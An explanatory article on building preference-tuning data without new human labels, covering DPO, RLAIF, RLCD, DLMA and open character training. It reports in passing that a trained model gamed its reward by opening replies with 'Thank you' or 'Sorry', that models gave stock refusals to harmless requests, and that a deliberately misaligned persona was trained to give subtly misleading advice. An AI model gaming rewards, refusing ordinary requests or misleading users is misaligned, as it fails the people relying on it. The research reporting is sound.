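# Building Preference Data Without New Human Labels: Contrasting Prompts, Models and Generation Pipelines

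## Preference pairs and where their labels come from

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. The marked answer is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. In the method's early years, the labels came from people who read both answers. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers have also taken labels from a second language model that reads the answers, or from how the answers were produced. For example, if a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model wrote the other, a rule can label the strong model's answer as chosen before anyone reads either.

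A generator is a model that writes the answers in preference pairs, and the trained model is the one that learns from those pairs. The same model can be both.

### Imitation, reward and reinforcement

A pretrained model mostly just continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues into scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. He describes preference tuning as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller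 gain in capability.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers by raising the probability it assigns to each word in them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers written by contractors. Imitation is limited because a model trained on mediocre answers learns to write mediocre answers, and nothing in the data marks what to avoid.

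For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer was changed so that the model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

The contractors had given only orderings, never such numbers. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a reader preferring answer A to answer B, for a prompt x, is

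P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. To fit the scores to the data, training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

averaged over all pairs, which pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the label. Add ten to every score and the loss stays exactly where it was. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and shifted the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

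In the last step the model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Without a brake, this process can drift toward text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

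maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability given by the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large β keeps the model close to the reference model. When people supply the labels, the whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

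### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ). Take logarithms, solve for r, and the result is

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

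so a model's own probabilities, set against those of the reference model, already amount to a reward. The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is identical in both, and it cancels. If log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) goes by the name of the log-ratio of an answer, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

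loss = −log σ( β × ( log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected ) )

and ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of pairs can minimise it.

At the start of training, the model and its reference copy are the same, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled preference is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some updates, for one pair, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The difference is 5, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.5. The modelled preference for the chosen answer rises to σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

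The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how badly the model currently orders the two. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model degenerate. However, the weighting also gives a mislabelled pair more influence than a correctly labelled one once the model has learned the right order. Swapping the label on the example pair, so that the better answer counts as rejected, raises the weight to 0.62.

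The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +7 and +2 would also have given a loss of 0.47, and so would −1 and −6, even though both answers would then have become less likely than they were at the start. The same is true of the underlying Bradley–Terry model, where hidden scores of 9 and 8 predict the same preference as scores of 3 and 2. Because the formula has no term for how good either answer is, two mediocre answers can still give a direction for training, provided the chosen one is better in the respect that matters. Training the model to imitate the chosen answer would require that answer to be good in itself.

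This is a property of the loss and does not guarantee the outcome. The loss also does not account for how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. A pair of nearly equal answers enters it in the same form as a pair with a good answer and a terrible one. The training result therefore depends on whether the label is right.

### A person, a judge, or the recipe

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

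To get a pair with a human label, a developer samples two answers from one model under one prompt. Suppose one answer recommends an app for the job, and the other also helps but mentions that the neighbour might object. A contractor reads both and picks the second. Each label requires someone to read two answers, and labellers don't always agree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. In earlier work, the Anthropic team had asked crowdworkers simply to pick the more harmless answer, and the resulting models often gave stock refusals. Bai and colleagues traced this to workers who had rewarded evasive answers.

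The second route keeps the two answers but replaces the contractor with a judge, a language model that reads finished answers and scores or ranks them. Training on the judge's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai and colleagues turned each pair into a multiple-choice question. They gave the judge the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They took the probabilities the judge gave to A and B, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the results, such as 0.7 and 0.3, as labels. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning settled on one option and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the team clamped them to between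 0.4 and 0.6.

The judge labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness in this way. For helpfulness the team kept 135,296 human comparisons, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels in this landmark AI-feedback project. AI judges are also biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and those of people. Under that definition, collecting more labels from the same judge does not reduce the bias.

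Both of these routes share a problem, largely regardless of who judges the answers. Two answers from one model under the same prompt are often so similar that there is little to label. Some pipelines draw many answers per prompt, hoping to find two that differ, but *Icon²* (2025) points out that this adds considerable computation.

The remaining route is to generate the two answers in different ways, so that the label follows from how each was produced. For the wifi question, the generator can answer once under an instruction to be harmless and once under an instruction to be harmful, and the first answer is labelled as chosen. The two answers can also be successive drafts. In Bai and colleagues' example, the model's first answer names an app called VeryEasyHack. The model then criticises that answer on request and rewrites it, and the new answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and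 warns of legal trouble. Bai and colleagues used such revisions only for SFT, but a draft and its revision also form a preference pair, labelled by the order in which they were written. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which uses opposed prompts, describes its labels as generated "by construction", and the phrase also applies to draft-and-revision pairs.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) lists how many answers per prompt a person or a judge must assess under several schemes. A random pair requires two, and UltraFeedback, a widely used recipe with a judge, requires four. Picking the best and worst answers from a pool requires assessing the whole pool, which in the paper's experiments meant answers from 30 models. Pairing answers from a large and a small model of the same family requires no assessment.

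A constructed label, however, is based on the method used to make the pair, so it is correct for a given pair only if the method worked that time. If a revision made a good draft worse, the worse version is still labeled as the chosen answer, and the error goes unnoticed because nobody compares the two.

### From an observation to a labelling rule

The first useful figures on how often a recipe can be trusted predate the method. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had crowdworkers converse with pairs of models and pick the more helpful and honest reply at each turn, which produced about 6,000 comparisons. The models ranged from 200 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size). All but two began with a prompt, in most cases a 4,600-word text with 14 sample conversations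 in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The team randomised which reply appeared first and slowed the faster model to match the other, so that workers could not easily guess which was which.

Larger models usually won. The 13-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million one in 87% of comparisons, and the 800-million model beat the 200-million one in 66%, but the 52-billion model beat the 13-billion one in only 55%. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and suspected that the gap was small because of the workers, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly. Prompts had a smaller effect. Models with all 14 sample conversations in the prompt beat versions of themselves with only one in 56% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion. The team left out models with neither a prompt nor a substitute for one,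 since these would not have kept to the form of a dialogue.

Each of these percentages is also the share of pairs on which a labelling rule would have agreed with the worker. The rule "larger is better", applied across a 65-fold difference in size, would agree with a single worker more often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, though the tasks and workers were different. The rule "more examples in the prompt is better" would do barely better than a coin flip. Hurried workers push all these figures toward 50%, so the rules are probably more reliable than the figures suggest, by an unknown amount. It is still clear that the reliability of the labels in any recipe depends on how much the two ways of producing an answer differ.

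In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a source of training data. Citing Askell and colleagues' result, they rank answers by the size of the model that wrote them and by the number and quality of the examples in its prompt. They also filter the resulting pairs because, as they acknowledge, the assumed ranking is often wrong for individual pairs. According to Melikidze and colleagues, pairs from a large and a small model were later used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025.

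### Context distillation, the method without a rejected answer

An older way to use a good prompt also comes from Askell and colleagues. A long prompt improves the answers but takes up room in the model's input every time, so they trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it, which they called context distillation. The loss is the KL divergence from p₀(X | C), the original model's predictions for a text X given the prompt C, to p(X), the predictions of the model being trained, without the prompt.

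They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over a mixture of general text and Stack Exchange questions, always with the prompt in front, and stored its 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to match these predictions. This differs from SFT on the text of the prompt itself, which the paper illustrates with a list of numbers. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list instead teaches the model that lists of numbers are common, but doesn't make it start its next text with 64. Distillation aims to reproduce the effect of having the text in context, and it came close, with workers preferring the model with the real prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

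Later work often uses a simpler variant, in which a model writes answers under the good prompt and SFT then trains on those answers with the prompt removed. Either way, training uses only the well-prompted behaviour, so the model can at best match it. A constructed preference pair keeps that answer as the chosen one and adds an answer from a worse prompt as the rejected one, so the loss can use the difference between them.

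A builder of preference pairs can vary the prompt and several other things, and the table lists the main options. The cleanest recipes change one and hold the rest fixed, although Kim and colleagues vary the model and prompt together.

| What differs between the two answers | Example | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One model answers under a request for a harmless reply, then under a request for a harmful one | The answer written under the request for the wanted trait is chosen |
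| Model | A model with 30 billion parameters and one with 7 billion answer the same question | The larger model's answer is chosen |
| Decoding, the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities | One answer comes from cautious settings, the other from settings that let many unlikely words through | The answer from the cautious settings is chosen |
| Pipeline step | A model writes a draft, then revises it | The revision is chosen |

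## Pairs from contrasting prompts

Yang and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD). One model writes both answers from opposed prompts, and the preference label depends on which prompt produced each answer.

### How RLCD builds a pair

The method starts from a pretrained model and a set of unfinished conversations. Yang and colleagues used slightly more than 40,000 conversations for harmlessness and about as many for helpfulness. Each conversation ends with the cue "Assistant:", and the model continues the text from there.

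RLCD makes the positive prompt by inserting a short description between "Assistant" and the colon, such as "Assistant (harmless, helpful response):". The negative prompt ends with "Assistant (harmful, unhelpful response):". The generator writes one answer to each prompt, and RLCD labels the answer to the positive prompt as chosen. It then follows ordinary RLHF, training a reward model on the pairs and using PPO to tune the pretrained model against it.

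For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs of descriptions, matching the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues gave their judge, and drew one pair at random each time. Some pairs name the trait ("ethical response" and "toxic response"), and others describe a character ("simulating a very kind person" and "simulating a really evil person"). For helpfulness, the team used only one pair, "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response". For a third task, writing story outlines, it used three contrasts, which covered how interesting, well formatted and relevant the outline was. In one of these, the answer began with either a promise of "interesting twists and turns" or the words "Here is a very generic outline".

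Many of the conversations contain earlier replies by the assistant, and RLCD also gives these the opposite description to the new reply. In a positive prompt, it labels the earlier replies "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response" and gives only the new one the good label. This is meant to widen the contrast, since the generator then continues a transcript in which the assistant is about to change its behaviour.

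In one harmlessness conversation, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone. LLaMA-7B wrote two answers under the same plain prompt, and both went along with the plan. When the same model was used as a judge, it still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. Under the contrasting prompts, the model called the claim a bad idea that could have serious consequences in the preferred answer and cheerfully encouraged it in the rejected one. Other pairs were less successful. When asked how to vandalise a mailbox, LLaMA-7B began the answer that was meant to be ethical with "OK then" and gave joke instructions. Under the negative prompt, the larger LLaMA-30B told the user that the request showed an inability to tell right from wrong. That was arguably the more ethical of its two answers, but RLCD still stored it as the rejected one.

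### Two rules for the prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible (the surface-form rule). If the positive prompt were a page of detailed guidelines and the negative prompt a single line, the answers would probably also differ in length and layout, and the reward model could learn to reward those features as a shortcut. Changing only a few words inside the same parentheses limits how the answers can differ.

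In practice, the team found the surface-form rule more useful to work on, because training amplified even small hints. They had to remove many mentions of politeness from the descriptions, since the trained model otherwise soon learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", an easy way to raise its reward. Similar wording does not prevent this, because politeness was part of what the positive prompt asked for.

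The choice of attribute can cause the same problem. Most of the harmlessness results come from descriptions that also ask for some helpfulness. With four pairs that mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics or offence, the trained model still beat an RLAIF model in 80.3% of GPT-4's comparisons, but it often gave irrelevant answers, which are rarely harmful.

### Results on LLaMA

The trained model in every experiment was LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's first-generation open models, released in 2023. The generator was either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. The team also built two models for comparison. For the RLAIF model, the generator wrote two answers from the same prompt and then judged them itself. The context-distillation model was trained by SFT on the positive answers alone.

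People compared 200 pairs of outputs for each matchup on an eight-point scale. Each rating was converted into two scores that add up to nine, so 4.5 each is a tie. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs and picked a winner for each. Each cell of the table lists RLCD's result first, and the last column is for the rescoring test described below.

| Task | Generator | RLCD vs RLAIF, GPT-4 (%) | RLCD vs RLAIF, people (out of 9) | Constructed labels vs a judge's labels on the same pairs, GPT-4 (%) |
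|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 7B | 84.8 / 15.2 | 5.62 / 3.38 | 86.0 / 14.0 |
| Harmlessness | 30B | 60.3 / 39.7 | 4.71 / 4.29 | 54.6 / 45.4 |
| Helpfulness | 7B | 85.4 / 14.6 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 86.3 / 13.7 |
| Helpfulness | 30B | 47.8 / 52.2 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.3 / 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 7B | 78.5 / 21.5 | 5.97 / 3.03 | 88.8 / 11.2 |
| Story outlines | 30B | 35.9 / 64.1 | 4.76 / 4.24 | 36.4 / 63.6 |

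RLCD won easily on all three tasks with the small generator, but its advantage mostly disappeared with the larger one. GPT-4 clearly preferred RLAIF's outlines in the larger-generator comparison, while human readers slightly preferred RLCD's. GPT-4 and the human readers agreed least on these outlines (59.0%), so it is hard to name a winner. RLCD's answers also tended to be longer (118 tokens against 35 for RLAIF on helpfulness with the 7B generator), which may have helped it with both GPT-4 and the human readers.

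Neither the positive wording alone nor RLAIF's use of probabilities as labels explains the 7B results. When the team gave RLAIF the positive prompt for both of its answers, RLCD still won 81.2% of the harmlessness comparisons and 89.9% of the helpfulness comparisons. A version of RLAIF with 0-or-1 labels lost by similar margins.

When the team improved the judge by adding the worked examples from Bai and colleagues' judging prompts, RLAIF with the 30B generator won on harmlessness, 57.9 to 42.1. But it lost on helpfulness, 43.1 to 56.9, and many of its answers had become the same stock reply. For example, when a user mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the assistant replied that it was not sure how to help.

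Comparing RLCD with context distillation, which used the same positive prompts, shows how much the rejected answers helped. With the 7B generator, people preferred RLCD on helpfulness by 5.73 to 3.27. They saw almost no difference on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49), although GPT-4 chose RLCD in 69.7% of cases. The evidence for adding rejected answers was therefore strong for helpfulness and outlines (5.67 to 3.33), but much weaker for harmlessness, the task that most obviously suits the method.

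### Relabelling the same pairs with a judge

RLCD differs from RLAIF in how it generates answers and how it labels them. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the contrasting prompts but had the generator label each pair, as in RLAIF. They then compared models trained on the two sets of labels.

With LLaMA-7B, the constructed labels won at least 86% of the time on every task. A model of that size could write a good and a bad answer on request but could not reliably tell them apart afterwards. With LLaMA-30B, the constructed labels won narrowly on harmlessness, lost narrowly on helpfulness and lost by 36.4 to 63.6 on outlines. The outline result nearly matches the 35.9 to 64.1 in the main comparison, which suggests that RLAIF's success on outlines came from its labels and had little to do with how it produced the answers.

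The advantage of constructing labels over judging them depends on how weak the available judge is. The quality of a constructed label depends on the contrast between the prompts, so a better judge doesn't improve it. Both LLaMA models were poor judges by later standards, and the 7B results are best read as evidence about small models from 2023. Judging does have a drawback that construction avoids, because the judge must read both answers at once. Yang and colleagues suspected that its accuracy might drop on texts much longer than theirs.

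### Why construction can beat a noisy judge

The paper's appendix explains this with a small model. Suppose each answer has some true amount of the attribute, such as harmlessness, and that the amounts under a given prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean set by the prompt and a standard deviation of 1. A judge perceives each amount with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the answer that seems to have more.

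In RLAIF, both answers come from the same prompt, and the judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. A label is wrong only when the combined error on the pair has the opposite sign to the true difference and is also larger in size. The error is as widely spread as the true difference, so it is larger half the time. It also has the opposite sign half the time, so a quarter of the labels are wrong. On hard pairs, where the true amounts differ by at most 0.2, the judge is right only 52.8% of the time.

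RLCD does not use the judge, so the accuracy of its labels depends on Δ, the distance between the two prompts' means. If Δ is 0, the prompts make no difference and half the labels are right, while if Δ is 3, about 98% are. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the constructed label was right on 57.4% of hard pairs, more often than the judge, even though it contains no information about the particular answers.

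The formula behind this is short. Among pairs whose true amounts differ by d, the chance that the positive answer is the better one is

P(label is right) = σ( Δ × d )

with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. For Δ = 3 and a typical hard pair with d = 0.1, this is σ(0.3), or 57.4%. A positive prompt that usually produces better answers makes it a reasonable bet that the positive answer is also ahead in a close race.

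The same assumptions show why a better judge reverses the result. For nearly equal answers, the constructed label beats the judge when Δ is above roughly 1.1. If the judge's error is half as large, Δ must exceed about 2.3. The rescoring test used the same prompts at both sizes, so a judge with less error could beat the labels constructed from them.

The value of 3 is only an illustration. When Yang and colleagues checked RLCD's actual labels against a reward model trained on human preferences, between 54% and 74% matched, far below 98%. The calculation also counts correct labels without measuring how useful each one is for training. A large enough Δ makes nearly every label correct, but it also makes every pair easy, and a reward model trained on easy pairs may be of little help with close ones. The team expected larger generators to vary less from one answer to the next, so they proposed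 milder contrasts for them. They did not test this, and used the same wording for both generators.

### Using the two prompts to score the pair

A constructed label treats a successful pair and a failed one alike. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, found a use for the two prompts after the answers exist. Their method, Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA), generates pairs with the same wording as RLCD and then asks how much more probable each finished answer is under the positive prompt than under the negative one. With a₁ for the answer to the positive prompt, a₂ for the other answer, q for the question, and p₊ and p₋ for the prompts, the score is

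R = log( π(a₁ | p₊, q) / π(a₁ | p₋, q) ) − log( π(a₂ | p₊, q) / π(a₂ | p₋, q) )

A high score means the first answer fits the positive prompt much better than the second. The generator only has to compute the probability of each of four prompt-and-answer combinations, and doesn't have to output a preference between the answers.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a user who writes "I hate my teacher" and an answer that begins "That is". A prompt that demands strict ethics makes "not" more likely as the next word, and a prompt that permits anything makes "good" more likely. They assume that this holds for every word, so that the gain in harmlessness from adding a word equals the log of the ratio between its probability under the positive prompt and its probability under the negative one. The sum of these gains is the reward for the whole answer, apart from a term that depends only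 on the question. This term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, much as Z(x) does in DPO. Liu and colleagues concede that the assumption may be rather strong.

DLMA then passes the score to DPO. The ordinary DPO loss has no term for the quality gap, and DLMA adds one:

loss = −log σ( β × ( log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected ) − β₁ × R )

where β is 0.1, β₁ is 0.2, and R is cut off at −40 and 40. Before training both log-ratios are 0, so for a pair with R = 30 the expression inside σ starts at −6. The pair pulls on the model with almost the full possible weight, 0.998, and keeps pulling hard until the log-ratios are far apart. A pair with R = −10, where the rejected answer fits the positive prompt better, starts at +2 and has a weight of only 0.12. DLMA never reverses a label. It turns down the influence of the pairs on which the two prompts seem to have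 failed.

Liu and colleagues tested DLMA on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with GPT-4 as the evaluator and ties allowed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions that invite harmful answers, the 7B DLMA model beat one trained with RLCD in 43% of comparisons and lost in 25%. Against RLAIF it won 56% and lost 8%. Most of the benefit came from the contrasting prompts. DLMA won 53% to 24% against a version of itself that wrote both answers under one prompt, but only 30% to 17% against a version without the score. It also beat untuned Llama 2 7B given the positive prompt, which context distillation would at best have matched, by 47% to 18%. Against a DPO model trained on the dataset's human labels, DLMA won 45% to 34%.

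The score looks accurate at first sight. On 1,000 pairs that the model had written under contrasting prompts, people agreed with the 7B model's score 79.4% of the time. When the same model read the answers and stated a choice, people agreed with it only 56.8% of the time, and agreement rose to only 66.2% with the 70B version of Llama 2.

However, some of that accuracy follows from how the pairs are constructed. An answer sampled under a prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than under a different one, so R will usually be positive for a contrasting pair whatever the quality of the answers, and to a large extent it recovers the constructed label. Better evidence for the score is that GPT-4 agreed with it more often when it was higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the positive answer in 35% of pairs with a score between 0 and 10 and in 80% of those above 30. The score also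 tracked GPT-4's preferences for answers that the model had written under a single prompt, where there was no constructed label to recover.

The score was little better than chance on answers the model had not generated itself. For the original answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, it matched the human labels 51.0% of the time with the 7B model and 53.6% with the 13B model. Liu and colleagues think this is because answers from elsewhere differ in many ways besides harmlessness, all of which affect the probabilities. A developer can therefore use the score to sort a model's own pairs but not to label an existing dataset.

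### A good answer to the wrong question

A model asked for a bad answer may write one that is too easy to spot. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) changes the instruction instead. The generator first answers the original instruction normally, and this becomes the chosen answer. It then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answers that as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original instruction. For example, if the original instruction asks for the worst-case running time of a sorting algorithm, the modified one might ask for the average case, and the rejected answer would be a careful explanation of the average case.

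This follows the reasoning behind the surface-form rule, although the two instructions are not matched word for word. Both answers are attempts at a good response, so they should differ little in fluency and tone. The main difference is whether the answer fits the question.

Wang and colleagues wanted to train a judge rather than an assistant. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, wrote pairs for 20,582 reasoning questions that people had put to chatbots. A model then judged each pair up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. Wang and colleagues kept one judgment that agreed with the constructed label and dropped the pair if there was none. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the remaining judgments and used the improved judge in the next round. Dropping pairs removes some bad labels, because a competent judge will seldom argue for the wrong answer in all 15 attempts, but it also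 removes some pairs that are merely difficult.

After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known winner, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Most of the gain came from safety and from a category of deliberately tricky chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on the easy chat questions fell by a point. The improvement was much smaller on MT-Bench, where the judge's agreement with human readers rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The training seems to have mainly taught the judge to catch answers that look right but aren't, and ordinary human preferences depend on much more than that.

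Wang and colleagues also tried asking the generator directly for a bad answer to the original question. One round of training on these pairs gave 80.7% on RewardBench, more than five points above the untrained judge but below the 83.8% from modified instructions. The same procedure with about 10,000 human annotations from the HelpSteer2 dataset levelled off at 87.0%, slightly below the score from the constructed pairs. However, a conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8%, so the constructed pairs had not beaten the best use of the human data.

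### Training a character into a model

Researchers have since used contrasting prompts to train whole personalities rather than single attributes. AI companies shape their assistants' manner and apparent values in a step called character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. Each constitution contains about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a willingness to tease the user gently.

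The chosen answers come from GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model. It receives the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and its reasoning begins with prewritten words that lead it to consider how to express the traits. The rejected answers come from the model to be trained (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B), which receives the same questions without the constitution or any request for a persona. The DPO data leave out the system prompt and the reasoning, so the model has to learn to show the character without instructions to do so.

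This recipe uses the trained model's default answer as the rejected one, with no negative prompt, so DPO trains the model directly away from its default behaviour. RLCD instead generates its rejected answers with a prompt that asks for bad behaviour, and many of them are answers the model would seldom produce without such a prompt.

This setup breaks the surface-form rule. The two answers come from different models as well as different prompts, so the trained model may pick up GLM's general habits along with the persona. Maiya and colleagues did not test a version in which one model wrote both answers. Training made their three models more alike. They measured how strongly each model favoured about 150 traits, and the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. They interpret this as convergence on the intended character, but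 the shared teacher could explain some of it.

DPO was also only the first half of the training. The second half was SFT on 10,000 reflections that the DPO-trained model wrote about its own character and 2,000 conversations it held with a copy of itself.

To test whether the character persisted, Maiya and colleagues asked models 500 questions, then asked again with an added instruction to drop it. They used eight such instructions, including "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier then predicted the persona from each answer. Models that had only been given the constitution as a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant's voice. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained models' personas were the easiest to identify, and the full training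 procedure did better than DPO alone.

DPO did worse on the other test, in which the original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which reaches 1 when every persona is identified correctly, was as follows.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
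| DPO, then SFT on the model's own reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on the pairs changed how the models behaved by default, but a single ordinary answer earlier in the conversation moved some of them back toward their earlier behavior. The added SFT fixed most of this. The scores depend on a classifier trained on answers the same models gave without the adversarial instructions. In a further test, the trained models were judged more coherent than prompted ones, in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the chosen answers, and the authors acknowledge that this kind of judging may introduce bias and circularity.

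The paper reports little or no loss of general ability except with the misaligned persona, but its results are somewhat more mixed. With a persona meant to promote human flourishing, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, although its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than ten points.

The label in a contrasting-prompt pair marks which answer shows more of the trait requested in the prompt, which is the better answer only if that trait is desirable. The misaligned persona shows this most clearly. Its constitution calls for advice that sounds plausible but misleads the user, so many of the chosen answers were subtly wrong, while the rejected ones were the model's normal, better answers. After DPO training on these pairs, Llama's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 59.2%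 to 41.9%.

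## Pairs from stronger and weaker models

Developers who use contrasting prompts have to name the trait they want, but they don't have to when they pair answers from a stronger and a weaker model, because the stronger model's answers are usually better in several ways at once. They only need to know which model is better, for example from its size or its place on a leaderboard. It is harder to predict what the trained model will learn from these pairs, since nobody has specified how the answers should differ.

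### Five LLaMA set-ups in a fixed order

Kim and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to train ALMoST, a 7-billion-parameter assistant based on the first LLaMA models. People supplied only ten seed questions and eight sample conversations. LLaMA-30B expanded the seeds into about 10,000 questions. The researchers ranked five combinations of model and prompt in advance, and each combination answered every question.

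| Assumed rank | Model | Sample conversations in the prompt | Wins over Alpaca-7B in 160 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | Three, rewritten to be longer and better laid out | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | Five from Askell and colleagues' prompt | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | Three from the same prompt | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | Three from the same prompt | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | One from the same prompt | 12 |

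The last column comes from a separate check in which GPT-4 compared each set-up's answers to 80 questions with those of Alpaca-7B, an open assistant from Stanford. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order swapped. The assumed ranking mostly held, but the bottom two set-ups won equally often, so the label on a pair from those two carries little information. The prompt also mattered more than model size. LLaMA-7B with the rewritten conversations won 52 times, more than LLaMA-30B with five of the original conversations, so a rule based on size alone would have put those two in the wrong order.

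Five ranked answers form ten pairs, so 10,000 questions could have produced as many as 100,000. Only 13,687 pairs remained after two filters.

The first filter removes answers that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It also keeps a pair only if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, or longer than M − S/2, where M is the mean length of the five answers in characters and S is their standard deviation. For example, if M is 400 and S is 200, the threshold is 300. A pair with a chosen answer of 350 characters stays even if the rejected answer is longer, but a pair with a chosen answer of 250 characters stays only if the rejected answer is shorter.

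The rule exists because very short answers from these models were often failures. When asked about the moon, LLaMA-13B replied "What would you like to know?", while the lower-ranked LLaMA-7B gave several facts. Kim and colleagues did not require the chosen answer to be the longer one, because the reward model would have learned to reward length.

For the second filter, the team trained a separate reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange and dropped every pair whose assumed ranking differed from that model's. StackExchange users vote on answers, so this filter brings some human judgement into the data.

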